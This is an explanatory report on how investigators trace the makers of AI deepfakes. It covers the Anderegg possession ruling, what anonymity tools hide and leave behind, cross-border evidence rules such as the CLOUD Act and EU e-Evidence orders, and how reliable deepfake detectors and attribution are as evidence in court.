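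On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, agreed with the district judge. The opinion, by Lee (2026), in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, turns on three Supreme Court decisions:

- *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) held that the government cannot punish people merely for possessing obscene material in their own homes.
- *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) allowed states to ban possession of sexual images of real children, even at home, because the ban protects the children in them.
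- *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) refused to extend that reasoning to images made without any real child.

Anderegg allegedly kept obscene images at home, and no real child appears in them. The judges concluded that *Stanley* protects him on the possession count.

Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), a summary published with the full opinion, lists the government's four arguments for a ban: abusers can use such images to groom children, the images normalise abuse, a ban would reduce demand for real abuse material, and real abuse is harder to identify without one. The last argument concerns content analysis. The government said AI images have become so realistic that prosecutors may be unable to prove that a picture shows a real child, and that police may waste time searching for children who do not exist.

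That is a serious practical problem, and it has grown since 2002. But the Supreme Court rejected the argument that year, saying the government may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. The appeals judges said they had misgivings about applying the 2002 decision to current technology, but that only the Supreme Court could change it. Two of the three, Lee and Kolar, added a separate opinion asking the Court for guidance.

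The ruling does not protect someone who keeps a sexual deepfake of a real child. Judge Lee noted that the Supreme Court's 2002 decision did not rule on altered pictures of real children, but said that they affect those children's interests and are closer to real abuse images. Prosecutors can also still charge people with making or sending obscene images. But the ruling removes the easiest charge to prove when the only evidence is a collection of wholly invented images on a home computer.

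In November 2026, *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of Generative AI* (Calvert, 2026) urged the Supreme Court to clarify the law. The government's normal 90 days to ask the court to hear the case ended on 23 November, unless it obtained more time or asked the Seventh Circuit to reconsider. Public reports do not make clear whether it did any of these three things. No verdict on the other three counts appears to be public.

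### What anonymity tools remove, and what they leave

Stolen keys and models run at home mainly affect the third link, between a fake and the account that made it. Other tools affect other links, and most of them hide an identity in one company's records without changing records held elsewhere.

| Tool | What it removes | What usually remains |
|---|---|---|
| VPN | The user's IP address in the website's log | Account details, login times and device details at the website; any logs the VPN company keeps |
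| Tor, a network that passes traffic through several volunteers' computers | The user's IP address, with no single company that knows both the user and the website | Whatever the user typed, uploaded or told other people; the user's own device |
| Throwaway email address or phone number | A real name on the account | Sign-up and login records at the email or phone company; links to other accounts |
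| Prepaid card | The bank's record of a named customer | When and where someone bought the card, and what else they paid for with it |
| Cryptocurrency | A name on the payment | For most currencies, a permanent public list of payments; customer records at exchanges that swap it for ordinary money |
| Stolen credentials | The user's identity, replaced by an innocent person's | Activity that does not fit the real customer; the trail of the theft; the records of whoever sold the credentials |
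| Local model | The company's log of prompts, uploads and outputs | The model, prompts and pictures on the user's device; the publication record |

**The file is fake.** None of these tools affects this link, which depends on the file itself and on what the victim knows.

Hiding the account behind a picture does not change the picture itself, so any traces of the tool that made it remain. These traces are much less useful when the model was run locally, because they lead to software that anyone can download and not to a company with records.

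Stolen credentials and local models are the biggest obstacles to showing that a certain account made a picture, as Microsoft and the Wisconsin police found. Throwaway accounts are less of an obstacle, provided that the service keeps its outputs. If police can match the exact picture to a throwaway account, they get a false name, but also the account's other pictures, uploads and login times. They can learn a lot about a user who makes fakes of five women from the same office, for example, even without a real name.

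A website's operator can nearly always identify the account that posted a file, whatever the poster did to hide. VPNs, Tor and throwaway addresses make it harder to link that account to anything else. In the nurse's case, police found the account used to generate the picture because it had used the same IP address as the forum post. If the son had used a VPN, hundreds of other customers could have shared that address, and police would have needed other evidence to link the two accounts, such as the picture itself.

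**A particular person used the account.** Almost every tool in the table is meant to hide this link, but it is also where police have the most ways around the tools. A reused phone number or email address can be enough to identify the person, as in the cases of Dazhon Darien and, allegedly, Arturo Hernandez.

Cryptocurrency can even make this easier to prove, because the payment record is permanent. In 2019 the US Justice Department announced that investigators had traced Bitcoin payments to Welcome to Video, a child abuse site on Tor, and that police in many countries had arrested more than 300 of its users. Tor had hidden the site's visitors, but many had bought their Bitcoin from exchanges that had identified them.

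When police can't identify users from network traffic, they can also target the users' devices. In 2015 the FBI took over Playpen, another abuse site on Tor, and ran it for about two weeks, sending visitors' computers code that reported their real IP addresses. Defendants around the country challenged the warrant because a single magistrate judge in Virginia had approved searches of computers far outside her district. Many judges found the warrant defective, though most still admitted the evidence. Few police forces could run an operation like this, and those that could are unlikely to do so for one fake nude.

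Some evidence survives all seven tools. The son in the nurse's case messaged a friend about what he was about to do, and that message would have been on the friend's phone even if the son had used a VPN, a false name and a model on his own laptop. The tools also do not affect what victims know about their acquaintances, but that knowledge is little help when the maker is a stranger seeking money.

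### The video call that cost Arup $25 million

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in the United Kingdom, asking for a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with what looked and sounded like the finance chief and several colleagues. After the call the employee made 15 transfers, totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million), to five bank accounts in Hong Kong. The employee discovered the fraud after checking with head office.

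Hong Kong police announced the case in February 2024 without naming the company, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. Police said everyone else on the call was fake. They believed the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance, using online footage of the real staff.

Content analysis could do little here. A video call leaves no file unless someone records it, and it was easy to prove that the colleagues were fake because the real ones could say they had not been on the call. The choice of victims would not have narrowed the list of suspects either, since anyone could have found the footage.

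The money was a better lead, because the fifteen transfers went to five bank accounts and banks have to verify who opens an account. But fraudsters often pay other people for the use of their accounts, or open accounts with stolen documents. At the same briefing, police described a different scheme, in which a gang used eight stolen identity cards to apply for 90 loans and open 54 bank accounts, and used deepfakes at least 20 times to get past face checks. The name on a bank account can therefore mislead investigators, just as the name on a stolen Azure key can.

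Police had arrested nobody for the Arup fraud when they announced it, and no arrest or charge appears to have become public since. The six arrests they had made were over the identity card scheme.

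## Evidence held in another country

Microsoft traced suspected members of Storm-2139 to four countries, while the group's relay saved pictures to a rented computer in Virginia. Legal process works well when the police, the company and the suspect are all in one country. When the company is abroad, investigators usually need help from that country's police and courts, or a treaty that lets them bypass those authorities. Many of the best-known generation services are American, so police elsewhere face this problem whenever they need a user's prompt from one of them.

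### Asking another government for help

The traditional method is mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to gather evidence for it, usually under a treaty. If French police want the prompts behind a fake from a company in California, the request goes through these steps:

1. A French prosecutor or judge writes a formal request that sets out the facts, the offence, the account and the reason the evidence matters.
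2. The justice ministry checks the request and sends it, with a translation, to the Office of International Affairs at the US Justice Department.
3. Lawyers there check it against the treaty and US law. A request for content has to show probable cause, a US standard that foreign police may never have had to meet, so the office often asks for more facts.
4. A US prosecutor applies to a judge for a warrant.
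5. The company gives the data to US authorities, who remove anything the warrant does not cover.
6. The evidence goes back to France through the same offices.

The European Commission puts the average wait for evidence requested through mutual legal assistance at about ten months, according to ComplexDiscovery's trade report *Seven days out*. Within the EU, a judge can instead send a European Investigation Order to another member state's authorities, which takes up to 120 days.

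These delays add up because each answer often supplies the detail needed for the next request. In the invented case of the nurse, police needed the forum's IP address to find the generation account, and needed the account before they could get a warrant for the prompts. If both companies had been abroad, police would have had to make three requests in a row. At ten months each, these would have taken two and a half years, and a service that deletes chats within 30 days would have erased the prompts long before then.

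Police can ask for the data to be preserved while they prepare the request. Countries that have joined the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, keep 24-hour contact points for this. But a US preservation request, even if renewed, expires after about six months, well before the average request for the data succeeds.

Some companies also answer requests from foreign police directly. US law generally stops communications providers from giving content to foreign governments, but lets them give account details voluntarily. The European Commission cited this dependence on companies' "good will" as one reason for writing new rules.

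### Direct orders under the CLOUD Act

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 made clear that a US warrant covers data that a company under US jurisdiction stores abroad. It also let the United States sign agreements under which a partner country's police can send orders directly to US companies, and US police can send them directly to companies in the partner country. The agreement with the United Kingdom took effect in October 2022 and the one with Australia in January 2024.

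Under the British agreement, police could order a US generation service to hand over a suspect's prompts without asking a US judge. The order must concern a serious crime, one with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and it must not target Americans or people in the United States.

The three-year minimum excludes many deepfake cases. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence in England and Wales to share a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, with a maximum sentence of two years. British police would need a more serious charge, such as blackmail or an offence involving images of children, to use the agreement.

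Britain has used its data access agreement with the United States mostly for live interception rather than to obtain stored records. The US Justice Department told Congress in late 2024 that British authorities had sent US companies more than 20,000 requests under the agreement, over 99% of them for live interception. The United States had sent British companies 63 requests.

The EU has no such agreement with the United States. Negotiations began in 2019, resumed in 2023 and were still unresolved in August 2026. ComplexDiscovery reports that the United States wants a framework with separate deals for each member state, while the EU wants one agreement for the whole union.

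### The EU's ten-day orders

Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has removed the second country's government from most of the process. A judge or prosecutor in one member state can send a European Production Order directly to a company's representative in another. The company must produce the data within ten days, wherever it stores them, or face a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover. Denmark opts out of EU criminal justice law, so the orders apply only in the other 26 member states.

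A European Preservation Order requires a company to keep specified data for 60 days, which can be extended once by 30 days. Prosecutors can use it for any crime, and can then request the data through a production order, an investigation order or mutual legal assistance.

The rules are stricter for more revealing data, as in the US Stored Communications Act. The table follows the text of the Regulation published by the Council of the EU.

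| Type of data | What a generation service might hold | Who must issue or approve the order | For which crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber data | Name, email address, phone number, payment details | A judge or public prosecutor | Any |
| Data requested only to identify a user | IP address, time and source port | A judge or public prosecutor | Any |
| Traffic data | Login history, device location | A judge | Those with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and some listed crimes |
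| Content | Prompts, uploaded photographs, finished fakes | A judge | The same as for traffic data |

The second row expressly includes the source port and the time, which police need when many customers share one IP address. These details help only if the company recorded them, and the Regulation does not require companies to log them in advance. A preservation order covers only data the company already holds when the order arrives.

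For traffic data and content, the ordering authority must also notify the authorities in the country where the company's representative is. The notified authorities have ten days to object, and the company must withhold the data until they clear the order or the time runs out. HaystackID's *The eight-hour clock starts today* lists four grounds for refusal: legal privilege or press freedom, a manifest breach of fundamental rights, double jeopardy, and, with exceptions, conduct that is not a crime in the notified country. The ordering authority need not notify the other country if the crime and the person whose data police want both appear to be in its own.

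In an emergency, the company has eight hours to hand over the data. An emergency means an imminent threat to someone's life, physical integrity or safety, including one caused by an attack on critical infrastructure. The company does not wait for the second country, which has 96 hours to object. If that country objects, the police must delete the data or restrict their use.

The three-year rule matters in Europe too. The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes without consent, but the maximum sentence need only be one year. France went further and set a maximum of three years for publishing such a deepfake online, and Italy set five for distributing harmful deepfakes. In a country that kept the maximum at one year, a prosecutor could get the name and card details on an account but not the prompts, unless the suspect had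 also committed a more serious crime. Those details might be enough to find the person but would be weaker proof of what they had done. Sexual abuse images of children are exempt from the rule.

Critics have focused on how little the company sees. GNET (2026), a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, points out that the certificate a company receives leaves out the assessment of whether the order is necessary and proportionate. Only the second country's authorities see that assessment, and only when they must be notified. A company can reject an order that is incomplete or plainly mistaken, but it can hardly judge whether the investigation justifies the order. The user usually learns of the order afterwards, if at all, and can then challenge it in the ordering country's courts.

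### Which generation services the EU orders reach

The Regulation covers phone and messaging companies, and companies that manage web addresses. It also covers online services that let users communicate, or that store or process data for users, if storage is "a defining component" of the service. Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts AI chatbots in the last group but warns that each service needs its own assessment.

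The Regulation probably covers a chatbot that saves every conversation and picture so that users can return to them, and a voice-cloning service that keeps a library of its customers' cloned voices. An image tool built into a social network has another ground for coverage, because the network's users can message each other. A "nudify" site, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, is harder to classify. If it keeps nothing for the customer, storage is hardly a defining part of the service, and its users communicate only with the site. It could fall outside the Regulation even though its server logs would be useful to police.

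The service must also have a substantial connection to the EU, such as an office or many users there, or advertising aimed at a member state. A website does not qualify just because people in the EU can open it. Services that qualify must appoint a representative in the EU, but an anonymous operator who is already breaking the law is unlikely to do so.

Prosecutors may have more success with companies that provide services to such an operator. The rules cover web address registrars and services that hide a registrant's identity, and the Council's text singles them out as useful for finding who is behind a website. The rules exclude financial services, so police need another legal route to follow a card payment to a bank abroad, although they can still order the website to produce its billing records.

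An order normally has to name the user or give an identifier such as a login, unless its only purpose is to identify the user. That exception could allow something like the American warrant in which investigators asked OpenAI who had written certain prompts. The identifying data in the Regulation are mainly IP addresses, ports and times, so it is unclear whether a company would have to search all its stored pictures for a match to a fake that police had found.

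### Where EU orders conflict with US law

An American company can give EU police a customer's name and payment details without breaking the Stored Communications Act, but a company covered by the Act generally cannot give them content. Such a company's representative in Dublin could therefore receive an order to hand over prompts that US law forbids the company to disclose.

The representative has ten days to file a reasoned objection, which puts the order on hold. If the ordering authority does not withdraw the order, a court in that authority's country weighs the two countries' interests and can uphold the order despite the US prohibition. The company's objection cannot rest solely on the data being on a server in the United States.

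The unsettled question of whether the Act covers generation services therefore matters in Europe. If courts decide that it does, the Act also protects prompts from direct orders by foreign police. Otherwise, the main US obstacle would disappear, so a ruling that weakened the protection of Americans' prompts could also make it easier for a prosecutor in Hamburg to get a German user's.

Switzerland has a similar rule. Steiger (2026), in *Schweizer Tech-Unternehmen dürfen Kundendaten direkt an EU-Strafverfolgungsbehörden herausgeben*, explains that Swiss companies can commit a crime by giving customer data directly to foreign prosecutors without permission or a legal basis. Since October they have been able to apply for a special permit to give data directly to EU authorities. That could matter for deepfake cases because Proton, a Swiss company that offers encrypted email and a VPN, is one of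 the companies that can apply. The United Kingdom is outside the EU system and still relies on mutual legal assistance or bilateral arrangements for evidence held there.

### The first months of the EU system

Most EU countries were not ready when the Regulation took effect. A companion directive governs how companies appoint their representatives, and each country had to write it into national law by February 2026. In March the Commission sent formal warnings to 22 countries that had not reported doing so. *EU e-Evidence day one is approaching*, an article by the law firm Bird & Bird on Conventus Law, counted eleven countries with legislation in August, six with drafts and ten with no public progress.

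Commission officials believe that police cannot send an order to a company that has been unable to appoint a representative because the relevant country has not passed the necessary law. The Dutch law firm Houthoff expects the Dutch legislation in early 2027 and warns that foreign authorities may try to send orders before then (*The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force*, 2026).

Germany was the best prepared, but only 193 of the roughly 9,000 companies its government had expected were registered by 18 August, according to Heuking's *E-Evidence Act in Force* (2026). Germany was also the only country likely to be able to both send and receive orders through the EU's secure computer system at the start, though authorities elsewhere can use other secure channels. Ireland is the most important country because many US technology companies have their European headquarters there. Its justice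 minister predicted that more than 600 companies would appoint representatives in Ireland and receive hundreds of thousands of production orders a year.

Morrison Foerster's *How to Prepare for an EU Law Enforcement Request* (2026) stated in September that authorities had begun issuing requests. In December, Morgan, Guard and Rexin's *e-Evidence Orders are coming, what can your organisation do to prepare?* more cautiously reported "indicators" of this, and named Germany, Finland, Italy, Slovakia and Sweden among the countries able to send e-Evidence orders. Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work together, has opened a hub to advise on the orders.

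There appear to be no public figures on how many orders companies have answered or how quickly, and no public deepfake case that used an order. The Commission must publish yearly statistics, including the type of data and whether the case was an emergency. Until it does, the ten-day legal deadline can't be taken as the actual response time.

### Following the payments in Operation Cumberland

Police worked across borders on AI-made abuse images before the new orders existed. In November 2024 Danish police arrested a man who ran a website selling sexual images of children that he had made with AI. Customers paid a small amount online for a password. Investigators used the payments to look for the customers, and Europol, the EU's police agency, passed the leads to the countries where the customers lived.

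Police in 19 countries took part in Operation Cumberland and made most of the arrests on the same day in February 2025. Europol announced that the police had identified 273 suspects, arrested 25, searched 33 homes and seized 173 devices.

This method relied far less on formal evidence from abroad than requesting someone's prompts would. Once police in Spain, for example, had a name and a payment, they could search the home under Spanish law and find their own evidence on the suspect's devices. Denmark, which led the case, is the only EU country outside the new Regulation.

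Cumberland is a less encouraging guide to tracing deepfakes. Europol described the images as fully AI-generated, so they need not have shown real children, and the 273 were suspected customers of the site, whose operator made the images. Someone who posts a fake for free leaves no list of buyers. Europol also complained that many countries had no law on such images, which may be one reason police had arrested fewer than one in ten of the suspects when it announced the results.

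### What changed when Telegram began to answer

In August 2024 South Koreans discovered networks of chat groups on Telegram, a messaging app, in which members shared sexual deepfakes of classmates, teachers and soldiers. Telegram is based in Dubai and had a reputation for ignoring police. That month French police arrested its founder, Pavel Durov, and in September the company changed its policy so that it could give authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users suspected of crimes.

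Korean police say Telegram began supplying data to them in October 2024. By spring 2025 they had sent about 950 requests and received answers to more than 95%. In January 2025 Seoul police arrested the leader of a Telegram group that had sexually exploited more than 200 people, partly with deepfakes. They described the case as the first in which Telegram had provided data to Korean investigators. A court sentenced him to life in prison that November.

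A phone number is an especially good lead in South Korea because people have to show identification to get one. The same reply from Telegram would be much less useful in a country where anyone can buy a SIM card with cash.

South Korea also publishes the share of reported crimes that its police clear, which is close to a success rate for tracing because clearing a crime normally means identifying and catching a suspect. Police cleared 47% of 156 deepfake sex crimes in 2021, 47% of 160 in 2022 and 52% of 180 in 2023. They arrested 120 people in 2023. In 2024 cases rose to 1,202 and arrests to 682, and four in five of those arrested were teenagers.

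Police recorded about 1,550 deepfake cases from November 2024 to October 2025, almost exactly the first year of Telegram's cooperation. They cleared roughly 77% of all online sex crimes in that period, a category that also includes secret filming and child abuse material.

The improvement fits the idea that Telegram's records made a large difference, but the 77% covers more than deepfakes, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier rates. Police also ran a large crackdown, and in autumn 2024 parliament made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes, which gave police many more people to arrest. Victims can often name a teenage suspect from their own school without help from Telegram.

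Even the earlier rates are higher than one might expect for crimes on an app that seldom answered police requests. But they cover only reported cases, and a victim who already suspects a classmate is probably more likely to go to the police than one who has no idea who made the fake.

Telegram's cooperation came from a change in company policy, made while its founder faced criminal charges in France. No treaty brought it about, and the company could reverse the policy.

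### The Paris inquiry into X and Grok

French prosecutors tried to get evidence from X, the social network linked to Grok, but the company and the US government resisted. The Paris prosecutor's office opened a criminal investigation in July 2025 into whether X had manipulated its recommendation algorithm. X publicly refused to hand over the algorithm and data about users' posts, and called the inquiry politically motivated. In January 2026, after Grok users made large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people, prosecutors widened the investigation to include sexual deepfakes.

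On 3 February investigators searched X's Paris office with help from Europol. Prosecutors also asked Elon Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to attend voluntary interviews in April, but Musk did not appear.

Investigators can search a local office without mutual legal assistance, but they get only what the staff there have or can access. Prosecutors also asked the United States for help. In April the Wall Street Journal reported that the Justice Department had refused in a letter to the French authorities, objecting that prosecutors were using criminal law to regulate speech on a US platform.

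The refusal concerned an investigation of the company. The US government might well have granted a request for the account details of one man who had made fakes of his neighbour, since sexual deepfakes are now a federal crime there too. But requests for mutual legal assistance go through a government department, which can refuse them for political as well as legal reasons.

In theory, the EU's new orders would let a French judge send one to X's representative in another member state, because prosecutors can use them in cases against companies. But as of August, France was not among the countries with legislation or a published draft, and X could still object that US law forbids it to hand over content.

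### People and companies beyond the court's reach

In October 2025 a New Jersey teenager sued the company behind Clothoff, a nudify app. According to her complaint, she was 14 when classmates used the app on photographs from her Instagram account. Local authorities declined to prosecute the classmates, citing the difficulty of getting evidence from their devices. The company might have records of who uploaded the photographs, but someone would have to compel it to produce them.

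TechCrunch, a technology news site, reported in January 2026 that her lawyers were still trying to notify the defendants of the case. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and the lawyers believe people in Belarus run it. A civil case cannot normally proceed until the plaintiff has served the defendant with the complaint. A US judge can allow service by email when the usual methods fail, and can enter a default judgment if nobody responds. But Steve Kramer ignored a default judgment while living in the United States, and an operator in Belarus would have even less reason to comply with one.

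Knowing who the maker is may not help either. Antonio Rotondo, an Australian living in the Philippines, made sexual deepfakes of women and girls, including pupils at a Brisbane private school, and published some on websites he ran. He also emailed fakes of current and former pupils to the school. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, knew who he was and ordered him to remove the images. He replied that the order meant nothing to him because he did not live in Australia.

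He then travelled to Australia, where police arrested him on the Gold Coast in October 2023. Information Age's *Deepfake creator jailed over sexualised images* (2026) reports that late that year he admitted breaching a court order to stop publishing the images, and a court fined him A$25,000 for contempt. In 2025 the Federal Court ordered him to pay a further A$343,500 in a civil case brought by the regulator.

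In his police interview, which the jury heard, he called making the fakes "fun" and compared it to having X-ray glasses. The jury convicted him of 17 offences, 11 of them for stalking, and in September 2026 a judge sentenced him to two years in prison. He had already served that time awaiting trial but remained in custody on other charges.

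## What detectors can and cannot show about a file

Evidence held abroad can take ten months to arrive, but investigators have the file from the first day. How much they can learn from a detector or model attribution depends on the examples used to train the software and on what has happened to the file since it was made.

### How developers train a detector

Early detectors looked for flaws that researchers had noticed themselves, such as odd blinking or warped faces, according to *LITE* (2026), a paper on deepfake detection. As generators improved, developers turned to neural networks that find the differences between real and fake files on their own. Training goes roughly like this:

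1. Developers collect many thousands of genuine and fake files and label each one.
2. The network gives a file a score, at first more or less at random, and a training program compares the score with the label.
3. The program adjusts the network slightly so that its next score will be closer to the label, and repeats this a very large number of times.
4. Developers test the network on files that they held back, and choose a threshold above which a score counts as "synthetic".

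Nobody specifies what the network should look for. It may learn to detect traces that a generator leaves in the fine detail of a picture, or any other difference between the genuine and fake training images. *VendorBench-100* (2026) warns that JPEG compression, the usual way of shrinking photographs, can be such a shortcut. If the developers took their genuine photographs from the web, where most had been through JPEG compression, and their fakes straight from a generator, the network could get a nearly perfect score by detecting compression. It would then classify any fake saved as a JPEG as genuine.

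*What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) describes a way to check test sets for such shortcuts. The researchers added a very simple classifier to general-purpose networks that had not been trained to find fakes, leaving the networks themselves unchanged. If this combination does well, the test set is partly solvable without any forensic skill, so a high score on it is weak evidence that a detector has that skill.

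Detectors are less reliable on files from new generators, whose traces differ from those in the training files. They are also less reliable on compressed files, because social networks save space by discarding fine detail, which is where many of the traces are. Re-recording is worse. If someone plays a cloned voice through a speaker and records it on a phone, the new file is a microphone recording, with a room's echo and background noise over whatever remains of the original. Reality Defender suspected that someone had done this to the Pikesville clip. Even a phone line can make a detector fail. ElevenLabs' classifier missed the New Hampshire robocall until Pindrop cleaned up the audio.

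Researchers often report a detector's performance as its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine file. Random guessing would score 50%. One detector scored about 99% on laboratory test sets but only 80–81% on a set of deepfakes gathered from the internet, according to the survey *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026).

Newer fakes can be even harder to detect. For *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025), Pirogov and Artemev made more than 500,000 deepfake images with up-to-date methods and tested existing detectors on them. Fewer than half of the detectors had an AUC above 60%, and the lowest was 50%. Ordinary JPEG compression or image enhancement could lower the scores significantly. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026), which covers 26 ways of making fakes, found that accuracy fell by 30% when part of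 the picture was covered, for example by a filter or by the viewers' comments that scroll across videos on some Asian platforms.

### A test on political deepfakes from social media

Fakes that researchers make for a test only approximate the ones people post. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested existing detectors on political deepfake images and videos that had already circulated on social media. It compared the results with a "dummy" baseline, which gives its answers without examining the file. In one comparison, only one detector, F3Net, was more accurate than the dummy.

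How damning that result is depends on the mix of files. If 80% of a test set is fake, a program that always answers "fake" is right 80% of the time, and a detector that scores 75% may still be detecting something useful. The result does show that nobody should rely on these detectors' verdicts alone. *Fit for Purpose?* blames a mismatch between the detectors and their use more than bad design, because developers had built many of them to catch one type of manipulation under controlled conditions. People who come across a picture online don't know which type of manipulation, if any, was used.

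The researchers also compressed and blurred the files again to see whether the detectors would do even worse. Performance mostly stayed within about 10% of what it had been, probably because social networks had already degraded the files rather than because the detectors were robust.

According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), an earlier test on circulating files, Deepfake-Eval-2024, found similarly sharp drops in accuracy outside the laboratory, and no commercial detector in it reached 90%. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) showed that some of the shortfall was avoidable by retuning a simple free detector to reach 81% accuracy on those files, almost level with the best commercial product at 82%.

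### Why most flagged files can be genuine

Even a much better detector can produce mostly false alarms if fakes are rare among the files it checks. Suppose people upload 1,000,000 files to a website and 1% of them are synthetic. A detector catches 95% of the synthetic files and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
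| Genuine | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 59,000 | 941,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,500 of the 59,000 flagged files (16%) are synthetic, even though the detector performs exactly as its maker promised. Genuine files outnumber synthetic ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on genuine files produces far more false flags than correct ones.

The same detector is far more useful to police who already have a reason to doubt a file. Suppose half of the pictures people bring to a police station, saying the scene never happened, are fakes. Then 95% of the pictures the detector flags will be fake. An expert's report of a detector's error rate is therefore incomplete without an estimate of how likely the file was to be fake before anyone tested it.

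Lowering the number of false alarms helps most. For nine in ten flagged uploads to be synthetic, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one genuine file in 940 while still catching 95% of the fakes. The site could also run a second detector on the 59,000 flagged files. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, 78% of the files that both flagged would be synthetic. But developers often train detectors on the same public datasets, so the detectors are likely to share some errors. For the same reason, the five detectors that Siwei Lyu ran on the Pikesville clip probably provided less evidence than five independent tests would.

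### Which tool made the picture?

Model attribution relies on generators leaving consistent traces in everything they make, much as a camera's sensor does. *Attribution as Retrieval* (Wang, Cheng et al., 2026) traces the research back to generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator. Researchers found that each GAN left a recognisable fingerprint, and that models with the same design left similar fingerprints even after retraining.

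This early work was "closed-set", meaning it assumed that each image came from one of the generators used in training. A closed-set system must pick one of those generators, so it will misidentify any image made with a tool released after training. Open-set methods can also group images from unfamiliar generators, but they usually need many images from each one.

Wang and colleagues treat the problem as a search instead. They keep a small library with a few sample pictures from each generator and look for the sample most similar to the picture in question. To add a new generator, they add a few of its pictures to the library.

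The method compares parts of the picture that people hardly see. A computer stores each pixel's red, green and blue values as numbers from 0 to 255, using eight binary digits for each. The last three digits change a value by at most seven, so they carry little of the visible image. The software discards the other five and turns the remaining three into a coarse pattern of dots. A neural network then compares these patterns. Its developers trained it first on ordinary photographs and then briefly on the samples in the library.

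With ten samples per generator, Wang and colleagues got these results on two large public collections of images:

| Test | Top match is right | Guessing at random |
|---|---|---|
| GenImage: eight generators, plus genuine photographs | 54% | 11% |
| WildFake: ten generators or groups of them, plus genuine photographs | 62% | 9% |
| GenImage: three broad families, plus genuine photographs | 89% | 25% |
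| WildFake: three broad families, plus genuine photographs | 72.5% | 25% |

The averages combine very different results for individual generators. In the first test, the method recognised 98.5% of images from BigGAN, an old generator, but only 24% of those from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 13% of those from Wukong, a close relative of it. Grouping the generators into families improves the scores, partly because there are fewer wrong answers to choose from, but it makes the result less useful to an investigator because a family does not identify a company to subpoena. The method also matched about 17% of the genuine photographs to a generator.

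The search always returns the closest sample, even if the real generator is missing from the library. This risks false attribution, which is naming the wrong tool, account or person as the source of a file. The likely harm here is delay. If police ask the wrong company to preserve its records, the right one may delete the prompts after 30 days. But police need no proof to request preservation, so when a match is doubtful they can send requests to the three or four most likely companies on the same afternoon.

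Even a correct match identifies the tool, not the user, because a generator leaves the same fingerprint in everyone's pictures. If a company runs the generator, investigators know where to send legal process, but a match to an open-weight model, like the one on Steven Anderegg's laptop, gives them no further lead. Watermarks identify the source far more reliably, but only a generator's developer can build them in.

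### Detectors in court

In US federal courts, an expert witness normally presents a detector's result to the jury. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the expert to use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case, and the judge can examine this at a pretrial hearing, as in the Pikesville case. The other side can cross-examine the expert about how the software works, how often it is wrong and whether the file was fit to test.

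The position is less clear if someone offers the software's output as evidence without an expert. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) describes lawyers who present an algorithm's authenticity check as if it were obviously reliable. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, is similarly concerned about witnesses who "pressed the button" but do not know how the system works.

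The committee proposed a new Rule 707, which would hold such output to the same standards as expert testimony, and took public comments from August 2025 to February 2026. Some commenters thought a rule was premature, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that parties were already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to normally require an expert, with exceptions for other convincing proof, but did not send the new draft out for comment. The committee above it decided in June not to act for now, according to the law firm Proskauer. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since reported that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project on AI evidence.

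The draft's explanatory note is still a good guide to what a judge might ask about a detector:

- Has anyone validated it in circumstances similar to this case?
- Was its training data representative?
- Have people independent of the developer evaluated it, and can the other side get access to it?
- Can someone reproduce the result?

These questions would be hard to answer for many detectors. Tests on clean studio audio would be little guide to how well a detector works on a voice recorded over a phone line. Pindrop gave no error rate for its match between the robocall and ElevenLabs. The note does allow for systems whose workings nobody can explain, including most neural networks, if an expert can show through validation studies that they rarely err.

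A second draft, Rule 901(c), covers the opposite situation, in which one side offers a recording as genuine and the other calls it a deepfake. Courts normally admit a recording if a jury could reasonably find it authentic, which is a low bar. Under the draft, the party alleging a deepfake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone had fabricated the item with AI. The side offering it would then have to convince the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. The committee has "prepared, but not approved" this rule (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, *Meeting Agenda*, 2026) and wants to hold it in reserve.

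The committee is waiting because judges have seen so few deepfake cases. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, had dealt with a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* concludes from the survey that simply calling evidence a deepfake is not enough to challenge it in most federal courtrooms.

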